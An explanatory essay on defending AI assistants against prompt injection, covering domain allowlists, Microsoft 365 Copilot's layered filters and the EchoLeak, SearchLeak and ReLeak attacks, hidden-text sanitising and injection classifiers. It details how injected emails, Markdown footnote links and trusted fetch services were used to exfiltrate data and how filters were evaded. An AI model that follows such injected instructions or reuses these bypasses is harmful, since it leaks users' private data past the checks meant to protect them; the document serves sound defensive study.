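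A trusted domain can also change owners. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers a form called Web-to-Lead that collects potential customers' details from a company's website. The security firm Noma wrote instructions into the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, about the entry, the agent gathered other customers' details and put them in the address of an image on my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce's policy still listed that domain as trusted, although its registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5.

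Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. The news site Salesforce Ben quotes Noma's finding that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without a bypass of the policy, so the rest of the list was effective. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began checking links its agents produce or open against a list of "Trusted URLs" kept by each customer's administrators.

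Lapsed domains were already a problem for ordinary websites. In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) used the Internet Archive to follow the Content Security Policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of 373 sites that listed domains for loading scripts, 50 (13%) had at some point trusted a domain that an attacker could have exploited. Some of these domains had expired or never had an owner. Others contained typos, including one that stayed in the credit bureau Experian's policy for seven months. A third group pointed to private network addresses, which an attacker on the visitor's local network could use. An expired domain is especially easy to miss because the policy becomes unsafe without anyone editing it.

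### How domain lists did on the web

Browser makers introduced Content Security Policy mainly to limit cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code inside somebody else's web page. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google engineers (2016) searched about 106 billion pages from the company's search index and found 26,011 distinct policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of those policies.

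That figure overstates the weakness of the lists, because most of the policies also allowed scripts written directly into the page, which removes the protection whatever domains are listed. Overall, 75.81% of the policies listed an unsafe domain. Of the 2,437 strictest policies, which had no such blanket permissions, the engineers could bypass 51%, and 42% listed an unsafe domain.

The unsafe domains mostly belonged to respectable companies. Many sites had addresses that returned data wrapped in a short script, and let whoever wrote the address choose part of that script. This didn't harm the site, so its owner had no reason to change it. But once another site listed the domain as trusted, an attacker could make the domain serve code the attacker had chosen. Of the 15 domains that policies listed most often for scripts, 14 had an unsafe address. Even if the ten worst domains had been fixed,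 attackers could still have bypassed 66% of all policies through the others.

Policies with longer lists were more likely to be bypassable. The median policy listed 12 domains, and the engineers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. If each domain independently had a 5% chance of containing an unsafe address, a list of n domains would be unsafe with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which is 14% for three domains, 46% for 12 and 82% for 33. Real lists repeat the same popular domains, so the risks aren't independent, but each new entry still gives an attacker another host to search.

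Narrower entries didn't solve the problem either. The second version of the standard let site owners list a particular folder on a domain. But to protect privacy, browsers ignore the folder restriction after a redirect, so a redirect on any listed host gave access to the rest of the domain.

These percentages don't carry over to AI assistants, because an attacker defeats a script policy through a listed host that serves code of the attacker's choosing, but steals data from an assistant through one that passes on what it receives. Both lists still share a weakness, which is that whoever writes them judges a domain by its owner, while an attacker looks for one useful function on it. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended dropping domain lists for scripts and giving each approved script a random single-use value that an attacker can't guess. OpenAI similarly replaced trust in a domain with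 a check on the exact address.

### The case for lists

A domain list still stops an attacker who has only an ordinary server, even if the model is completely deceived. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this at eBay in *Silent Egress*, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the software gave the model the page's text along with some secret data. The page contained a plain instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

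The researchers tried four places on the page for the instruction. They also varied whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether it sent the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a filter on the answer would have missed them. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server.

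They then took one simple version of the attack and tested defences against it, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
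| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on addresses | 23% | 0% |
| Check for random-looking data | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the attack fooled the model every time, but no data leaked. The warning and the tags help only if they change the model's behavior, which was hard to do with this model. An allowlist also doesn't need to recognise the secret, so splitting or encoding the secret doesn't get around it.

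Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list, so a strict list was bound to block it. The result confirms that a check outside the model keeps working when the model is deceived, but it doesn't show how often a real list contains a domain like docs.google.com. They also warn that attackers can get around such a list by using hacked legitimate sites, hijacked subdomains, or redirects on trusted hosts.

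The perfect score for "redirect detection" is weaker evidence. Despite its name, this defence was a blocklist of suspicious patterns, including certain domain endings and words such as "collect" and "steal" in the address. The paper's sample attack uses an address containing "collect", and an attacker could pick another word. The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking data while the check was on, but they don't explain how it would have known the check was on.

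### What a list needs, and what it costs

The first requirement is to name exact hosts. The list in *Silent Egress* did this, whereas Writer's entry covered everyone on a shared network. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to add each site explicitly and to avoid wildcards, which cover a whole group of addresses, when they would include sites where anyone can publish. It also recommends blocking images from a listed site unless the agent is meant to show them. With images blocked, Superhuman's assistant could have linked to a Google document without the browser automatically submitting a form, although a user could still have clicked a malicious link.

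Listing exact domain names isn't enough for a host that does many things, so the rule must also cover the function or account, as Anthropic's now does. Someone must also check that the domains still belong to the same owners. The list has to apply to every route the agent has to the network, or the agent can use another route to fetch a page that the browser would have blocked.

The hosts that users most want on the list are often the hardest to make safe. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how to let one of its newer agents work with outside sources such as Google Drive, and gives docs.google.com as an example of an address to trust. Trusting that host doesn't necessarily let data leak, since much depends on whether the agent can display images from it or open addresses on it. But Superhuman's emails reached an attacker through the same host, and the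 guide's short instructions don't mention this.

Lists of trusted domains also take work to maintain. When Salesforce announced that it would enforce its lists from 8 September 2025, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Website owners have struggled with similar work. Roth and colleagues found that Airbnb began testing a script policy in November 2014 but didn't settle on a limited list, of 33 sites, until March 2018. For much of that time, its policy let any site with an encrypted connection supply scripts. Of 449 sites that tested a policy restricting content, only 130 went on to enforce one.

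The frequent warnings that OpenAI objects to matter much more for a general assistant than for an agent with a narrow job. Anthropic lets developers who use web_fetch restrict it to domains they choose. Willison thought in 2025 that this could be a safe basis for new tools if none of the chosen domains could leak data, a condition he called "a tricky proposition". A developer whose agent uses two or three reference works can check those sites thoroughly. A research agent has to read sites that nobody could name in advance, and a list short enough to check would block most of them.

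## Microsoft 365 Copilot: several filters in a row

A company that knows its domain list has gaps can put other filters in front of it. Each filter can then be imperfect, because an attack has to get past all of them. Microsoft protected 365 Copilot this way, and researchers have described in detail how they bypassed the filters.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it something, software searches the employee's mailbox, files and chat history for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Only employees can talk to Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search may pass that email to the model.

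### EchoLeak and its four barriers

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the start-up Aim Security, reported an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. The attack still requires the victim to ask Copilot a question that makes its search retrieve the email.

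Aim Labs wrote a long email in sections so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. Each section was presented as a guide to a different staff matter, such as onboarding or leave, and each contained the same instructions. According to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the discoverers' own report, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email when the user asked about various topics. The attack then had to pass four barriers.

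Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injections before the model read it. Aim Labs got its instructions past the classifier by addressing them to the employee who received the email and never mentioning AI or Copilot. The classifier relied on a visible difference between instructions for a model and instructions for a person, and an office inbox is full of instructions for people. Ravia adds that developers have few real injections to train such a classifier on.

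**Link redaction.** A second filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. It recognised the usual Markdown form, which puts the address straight after the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to appear elsewhere, like a footnote, and the filter missed that form, but the program that displayed the answers recognised both. Microsoft had assumed that the filter and the display program recognised the same links. With this gap alone, the attack worked if the user clicked the link.

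**Automatically loaded images.** Images load without a click, so Microsoft applied the same redaction to them. But Markdown also has a footnote form for images, and the filter missed it for the same reason.

**The Content Security Policy.** The browser still refused to load an image from the attacker's server, because Copilot's policy allowed images only from listed domains. The list that Ravia prints has 29 distinct entries, 11 of them wildcards, and most belong to Microsoft. The assumption was that these services would not forward requests. Aim Labs searched for one that would and found a SharePoint function, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a Teams preview service that fetched any address it received, with no invitation needed. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data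 in the address.

By Ravia's account, the Teams service fetched the address itself, so the browser would not have followed a redirect. Checking every redirect would therefore have missed this request, though it would have helped against Tenable's bing.com links. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, nonetheless described the service as an open redirect.

The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally cites the messages it uses, but it left out the attacker's email, so the user had no sign of where the odd answer came from.

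### Reprompt and SearchLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft began stripping footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content after the EchoLeak attack. The next two attacks got in through a link that contained a ready-made prompt, so they didn't need outside content. Many AI products offer such links so that a website or a colleague can send someone straight to a question. Tenable had already reported the same weakness in ChatGPT.

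*Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected, so Reprompt didn't test the EchoLeak repair directly. The attack got past a safeguard against leaks. Copilot could remove private data from a web address before opening it, but it did this only for the first request. Varonis used the injected prompt to instruct Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

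The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions based on what Copilot had revealed, so inspecting the original link would not have shown most of the data that Copilot went on to send. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported on 14 January that Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Varonis doesn't say whether anyone had exploited it.

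Five months later Varonis published *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), an attack on the business product. Copilot's Enterprise Search, which covers a company's emails, meetings and files, also accepted a query in a link. The search engine was supposed to look for the words in the query, but Copilot followed them as instructions. Varonis was surprised that the method from Reprompt worked there, given the extra protections business products are supposed to have.

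Copilot's answer then had to get past a sanitiser. Microsoft knew that an answer might contain HTML, the code that web pages are written in, so the sanitiser wrapped each finished answer to make the browser display any HTML as plain text. But Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, so the browser loaded the image and sent the data before the sanitiser acted.

The image address pointed to Bing, which the Content Security Policy allowed. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. The attacker's address, which contained the subject line of an email, went to Bing as the picture to look up. Ravia's report had shown bing.com on Copilot's list a year earlier.

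SearchLeak bypassed the EchoLeak repair by delivering its instructions in a link, where a filter on incoming emails wouldn't detect them, and by sending the data out through Bing instead of Teams. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation, and says Microsoft had already fully mitigated it.

In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another attack on Copilot Personal that used a prefilled prompt. These prompts normally waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented addition to the link made them run immediately. Varonis learned of the addition from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible.

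### The Copilot Cowork file leak

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account. Because it can send messages, Microsoft made it ask the user before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) publicised on 26 May, found that Cowork didn't ask before sending messages to the user's own account, and that users had no setting to change this.

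Even a message to oneself can contain an image from an outside website. When the user opens the message, Outlook or Teams loads the image and sends the image's address to the attacker. The fixes to Copilot's own answers didn't help, because a different program displayed the message. Cowork could also create download links that work without a login. Following the injected instructions, it put those links into image addresses, so the attacker received whole files rather than just a line of text.

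PromptArmor hid the injection in a skill, a file of instructions that users can download and add to Cowork for a particular kind of task. The injection took up five of the file's 81 lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models Cowork chose between. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them.

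PromptArmor published this as a design risk, not a bug, and reports no fix or exploitation. It suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, which stops the links from working but also prevents employees from printing the files or opening them in Word.

PromptArmor privately reported a separate Cowork flaw on 24 June 2026. Cowork runs code in a sandbox with no access to outside servers. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a service outside the sandbox that copied files in and out and would fetch a file from any address. Malicious code in a skill used the service to receive commands and send back results, even after the user had pressed the stop button. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

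### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December. As with EchoLeak, each begins with an email that the victim never opens. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that a sandbox's block on outgoing traffic failed. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the image request went through Bing, as it had in SearchLeak.

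Microsoft fixed the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no exploitation. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. In August another company, Rubrik, had used a malicious document to break out of Copilot's sandbox. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows that the attacker could then send Copilot prompts and read its replies during the victim's session.

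Teams previews, Bing's image search and Cowork's file copying were all trusted Microsoft services that would contact any address on request.

### The arithmetic of layers

The argument for stacking filters is that their miss rates multiply, so no single filter has to be very good. If four filters each miss 10% of attacks, and they miss them independently, one attack in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all four.

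Filters are independent if getting past one makes an attack no more likely to get past the next. If they aren't independent, each factor after the first has to be the share of attacks that pass that filter among those that passed all the earlier ones. In EchoLeak, the footnote form got past both link redaction and image redaction. The third barrier therefore gave no added protection against an attack that used this form, and the third factor was 1, not 0.1.

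Even a small blind spot shared by all the filters makes the calculation wrong. Suppose each filter still misses 10% of attacks, but some of those are attacks that all the filters miss, and the filters miss the rest independently.

| Share of attacks that every filter misses | Pass four filters | Pass eight filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 912 | 1 in 1,000 |
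| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

If every filter misses the same 1% of attacks, four filters let through about a hundred times as many attacks as the simple calculation predicts, and doubling the number of filters barely helps. Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since each one still stops 90% of attacks.

These figures also assume that attacks are drawn at random from a large collection. A real attacker can revise one message until it passes all four filters, then send it to everyone. If the filters treat identical messages identically, 10,000 copies sent to similar inboxes produce up to 10,000 successes, whereas the simple calculation predicts one.

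An attacker may need fewer than 10,000 attempts to find a message that gets past all four filters. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance and the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, it takes 10,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can see which filter stopped the attack can work on one filter at a time. At a 10% chance per attempt, each filter takes ten attempts on average, so all four take 40. This assumes that changing the message to pass one filter doesn't make it fail another.

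Aim Labs worked roughly this way. When Copilot removed a link, the researchers could see it was missing and try another form. When the browser blocked an image, they could read the list of permitted domains and look for one that suited the attack. The three tricks were easy to combine because one concerned the email's wording, another the link's form, and the third the address it pointed to.

### When layers are independent

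Filters are closest to independent when they check different things and make different assumptions. Copilot's classifier and its Content Security Policy were fairly close to independent. Rewording an email to sound like office business doesn't help an attacker find a Microsoft service that forwards data, so Aim Labs had to find a separate way past each filter.

Link redaction and the Content Security Policy both accepted addresses that belonged to Microsoft, even though Microsoft's software applied the first and the browser applied the second. This shared assumption that Microsoft addresses were safe mattered more than where each filter ran. Even if the redaction filter had recognised footnote-style links, it might have let the Teams address through as an internal one.

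A filter also has to act in time and cover the application where the attack happens. SearchLeak's sanitiser would have neutralised the image if it had acted before the browser displayed the answer, but it ran too late to count as a layer of protection. Protections in Copilot's chat window likewise don't count when the image loads in Outlook.

Reddy and Gujral conclude from EchoLeak that "no single measure suffices" and recommend more layers. They list eight defences and mark which steps of the attack each should stop. They ran no experiments, and some of the marks look optimistic, but the comparison helps to show which defences overlap. They expect a strict Content Security Policy to close the Teams route, and advise allowing only a company's own domains, with no wildcards. But Teams was one of Microsoft's own domains, so the policy would have stopped EchoLeak only if Microsoft had also left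 that particular Teams host off the list.

An email from outside the company caused Copilot to look for the most sensitive information in its other material, and Ravia points out that none of the four barriers checked for this. Ravia calls it a "scope violation" and considers it the clearest warning sign in the attack. Willison doubts that such a familiar weakness needs a new name. A check on whether a stranger's email may influence the use of private files would add more protection than another filter on the email's wording, the form of a link or the owner of a domain, because it would not depend on any of them.

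### What the layers achieved

Microsoft's filters did make these attacks harder. Without link redaction and the Content Security Policy, Aim Labs could have used the plain image trick that worked on ChatGPT in 2023. Instead it had to search Microsoft's services for a working route, and the first it found, through SharePoint, needed the victim's cooperation. Taler writes that SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws, so fixing any one would have broken that attack. Layers therefore help the defender, even if the attacker can later replace the broken part, as when Bing took the place of Teams.

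Skilled researchers found these flaws, and Microsoft has fixed all of them except the Cowork file leak. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a fix can reach every customer at once. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, says that customers had nothing to install and records no exploitation. Varonis also saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch.

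That record is encouraging, but these attacks are hard to notice. Varonis points out that CoSnitch's requests looked the same as those Copilot makes whenever it summarises a web page. Microsoft could search its own logs for requests that passed through Teams or Bing, though it doesn't say in its advisories what it checked.

Microsoft also took months to fix these flaws. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026, so anyone else who found it had eight months to use it.

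## Cleaning the text and detecting injected instructions

Most of the filters that researchers bypassed in ChatGPT, Copilot and similar products check outgoing content. A defender can also sanitise incoming text or run an injection classifier on it. If either worked reliably, a gap in an outbound filter would matter much less, because the attacker's instructions would not reach the model.

### Removing hidden text

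An attacker who expects a person to look at a document has to hide the instructions from that person while leaving them readable to software. In hiring, for example, a recruiter may open a CV that a model has scored. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) covers eight ways to hide or disguise text in a CV. The applicant can match the text's colour to the page, set the font size to zero, mark the text as hidden or place it off the page. The applicant can also put it in the document's metadata or in comments in its code, neither of which appears on screen. To defeat a filter that searches for particular words, the applicant can put invisible Unicode characters between the letters or swap some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet.

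Each trick has a fairly simple remedy. Barach's program works out which text a browser would display and discards the rest. It then deletes the invisible characters, which can damage legitimate text because Persian spelling uses one of them. Next, it changes lookalike letters back to Latin ones. Finally, it blanks out phrases that match a list of known instructions.

In Barach's tests on synthetic CVs, 16.7% of attacks still worked after this cleaning, and every attack the program's detector missed was in visible text. Putting markers around the CV, with a notice that everything inside was only data, stopped the remaining attacks. But the screening model was a simulation that looked for instructions only outside the markers, so the markers were bound to work. In the eBay experiment, which used a real model, similar tags around a web page did not stop any attacks.

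In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found deliberately hidden text in about 1% of them. Their main detector flags text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches its background, or leaves almost no marks when software draws the page. A language model then checks the flagged excerpts, because some hidden text is innocent, such as a leftover watermark. From manual checks, the researchers estimate that 86% of the CVs they flagged this way were real cases. Checking each CV costs about a hundredth of a cent.

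The other detector looks for words that software extracts from the file but that don't appear in a picture of the page. It was right 93% of the time but cost 134 times as much, and its vision model sometimes labeled visible text as hidden.

Neither detector needs to recognise an attack's wording, which mattered because over 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. Most were lists of skills or invented experience. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to fool keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues also tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden text. One detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 CVs in total.

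That comparison is somewhat unfair to the general detectors, since they look for instructions and a hidden list of skills contains none. Both of the researchers' own methods had also already found all 100 cases, so the test can't measure how many cases those methods miss.

Cleaning a page's text doesn't remove words inside an image. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers, who work for the rival browser company Brave, wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. Comet's software recognised the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question, without separating the two.

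Another AI browser, Fellou, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but still followed visible ones. It sent a page's contents to its model whenever a user told it to open the page, so an attack could work without the user asking for a summary.

### Reading the input as the target does

To clean a screenshot, a filter would have to recognise every word that the browser's software recognises. If the filter is slightly worse than that software at reading faint text, the attack gets through. More generally, a filter protects a program only if it interprets the input the same way the program does.

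*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) gave the first full account of this problem, though Vern Paxson described several of the same attacks at about the same time. The paper studied network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of a network's traffic for strings known from earlier attacks. Data crosses a network in small packets that the receiving computer reassembles, so the detection system has to predict the result.

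Suppose the monitor searches for the word "attack". An intruder can send the word one letter per packet and add an extra packet, containing an X, that the receiver will reject, perhaps because its checksum is wrong. If the monitor accepts that packet, it records "attXack" and raises no alarm, while the receiver gets "attack". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. Evasion is the opposite: the receiver accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy is missing a letter. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but allows more evasion, so to prevent both, the monitor must accept exactly the packets that the receiver accepts.

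The monitor often can't tell from the traffic alone what text the receiver will read. When two pieces of a packet overlapped, Windows NT always kept the older data, while some other operating systems could keep the newer, so the same packets could produce different text on different machines. Ptacek and Newsham call a case ambiguous when the monitor needs a second source of information to resolve it, such as the receiver's operating system. They tested four of the most popular products and found all of them vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

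The footnote-style links in EchoLeak evaded the filter because it missed a form of link that Copilot's display program accepted. Microsoft could fix that mismatch by adding that form to the filter, since Markdown has a limited number of ways to write a link.

A language model can understand an instruction in many languages, with letters missing, in Base64, or reworded so that it shares no words with earlier attacks. A filter can decode Base64 and translate Welsh, but it also has to handle Welsh written in Base64, and a paraphrase of either. An engineer in 1998 could look up how an operating system treated overlapping packets, but nobody has a list of everything a model can understand, and the list would change with each new model.

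A defender can use another language model as the filter, which narrows the gap between how the filter and the protected model interpret text. The two models may still interpret a passage differently, and the filtering model can itself follow instructions in the text it is checking.

### Attacks with nothing to remove

Even a filter that matched the model exactly would struggle with the restructuring email that OpenAI published in March 2026, which worked as an attack in half of the company's tests. All of its text could be visible. The email mentions a meeting the previous Thursday and lists several tasks. The first is to look up an employee's name and address, and the others are ordinary, such as finishing job descriptions by Wednesday. It later claims that the assistant has permission to submit the employee's details to a compliance system.

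Radware, whose researchers wrote the email, points out that an attacker could hide the instructions with white text or tiny fonts. It recommends stripping hidden text but considers this far less effective against an attack that manipulates a trusted agent. The attacker may not need to hide anything, because someone who asks an assistant to go through the day's emails may never open most of them. A job applicant who puts instructions in a CV, by contrast, has to worry that a recruiter will open it.

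Many security companies recommend what OpenAI calls "AI firewalling", in which a program between the agent and the outside world classifies incoming text as an attack or harmless. OpenAI likens this task to detecting a lie and reports that such systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

Recognising the restructuring email as an attack would require knowing whether the meeting took place, whether the user had asked for the materials, and whether the company really uses that compliance system. The email contains none of this information. The case is ambiguous in Ptacek and Newsham's sense, but facts about the user's working life are much harder to supply to a filter than the name of an operating system.

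OpenAI gives no figures for how often these filters fail, and its argument is strongest against a filter that reads each message alone. A filter that also received the user's request could detect that submitting an employee's address wasn't part of it. This would help when the request is narrow, but it would help less in OpenAI's test, where the user told the assistant to check every source that might have information about a new employee process.

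### Injection classifiers and the LLMail-Inject contest

To train an injection classifier, developers collect texts and label each one as an attack or as harmless. Training adjusts the classifier until it gives attacks high scores and harmless texts low ones. The developers then choose a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

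How well a trained classifier works depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lists unfamiliar phrasing and document types among the recurring weaknesses of these classifiers. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers designed for chat safety on command-line agents. About 44% of a set of especially successful attacks still worked with these classifiers in place. Defensive instructions in the agent's prompt did better, cutting the success rate from 58% to 14%, though some models then did their ordinary work less well.

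Microsoft tested several detectors in a public contest between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send a message its user hadn't requested. Participants knew which defence they faced, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and weren't penalised for failing.

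One defence was Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft also sells. Another was the judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an email contained an injection. TaskTracker, like Anthropic's probes, uses a model's internal activations. It compares the activations from before and after the model reads the email for signs that the model's task has changed.

The table gives first-round results. The second column covers a level in which GPT-4o-mini was the assistant and the attacker had to steal a budget figure from another email. The third column averages over all levels, counting only teams that eventually succeeded. The fourth column shows how the detectors did when the organisers reran them on 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool. The last column shows how the detectors did on 1,000 real emails sent at the energy company Enron, where their thresholds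 may have been different.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | Not given | 99.8% | 10% |

The text classifier did worst, even though companies use this kind of filter in real products. Many of the attacks looked like ordinary office mail, as did the EchoLeak email that got past Copilot's classifier. One successful entry was a chatty note from "Nate", who said the boss was yelling about a missing confirmation and promised pizza and beer to whoever sent it. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that text classifiers may not be able to tell such attacks from the instructions that real emails usually contain.

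For the second round, Microsoft added a blocklist of earlier attacks that also covered paraphrases. The organisers generated rewordings of each sentence and used them to decide how similar a new sentence had to be before the filter blocked it. Participants had to find new approaches, and their attacks became harder to detect. The original text classifier caught only 43% of the second-round attacks, an updated version caught 49%, and the judge still caught 96.5%.

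No team beat the full set of defences in the second round when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. The blocklist may have helped, but the organisers also changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, TaskTracker and the assistant's instructions, so the contest can't show how much each change contributed.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks are so rare in ordinary mail that with a 5% false alarm rate, or even 1%, nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, ten of which contain an attack. A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless documents. Even if it also catches all ten attacks, only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

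Axelsson worked out the same problem for network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). If b is the share of documents that contain attacks, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, this share depends mostly on f. In Axelsson's example, intrusions affect 20 of a million log records. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the system detects every intrusion, and about 58% if it detects only 70%.

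The next table applies the formula to ten attacks in a million documents, assuming the classifier catches all ten.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

On the Enron emails, the contest's judge would be in the second row and the combined defences in the first. The text classifier raised no false alarms, but 1,000 emails are too few to establish a very low rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless documents would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million of them, yet it has about a 5% chance of raising none in 1,000 (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05).

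CVs are a much easier case because about 1% of them contain hidden text. Zhang and colleagues found through manual checks that their main detector wrongly flagged only about 0.18% of harmless CVs, so most of its alarms were real. If only ten in a million documents contained attacks, the same error rate would produce about 1,800 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real.

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false. A company can have the classifier block documents automatically instead of relying on people to respond, but at a 1% false alarm rate its agents would miss 10,000 of every million harmless documents, some of which might be ones the user asked about.

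CausalArmor, a system by Kim and colleagues, reduces the number of checks by running them only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message. A smaller model then measures how much each part of the input contributed to the proposal. For a part X, the measure is log P(action | all the input) − log P(action | the input without X), with the difference divided by the length of the action. If a piece of outside text contributed nearly as much as the user's request, or more, another model removes the instructions from it. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning after that text, which may already repeat the attacker's aims. The agent then decides again.

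On two benchmarks, CausalArmor brought the attack success rate close to zero while the agents did their normal work about as well as without a defence. There are also fewer harmless cases to check. If only one harmless document in a thousand leads to a risky action, the million documents produce about 1,000 harmless proposals. A 1% false alarm rate then gives ten false alarms, about as many as there are attacks. But users sometimes want an agent to do what an email asks, and then the email should strongly influence what the agent does. Good benchmark results also don't guarantee that a detector will keep working against attackers who adapt to it.

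### What classifiers do well

Classifiers stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the first round of Microsoft's contest, about 41,000 submissions made the assistant use its email tool, and the detectors flagged 34,000 of them, or 83%. That rate understates the detectors' performance, because the total includes levels that had no detector.

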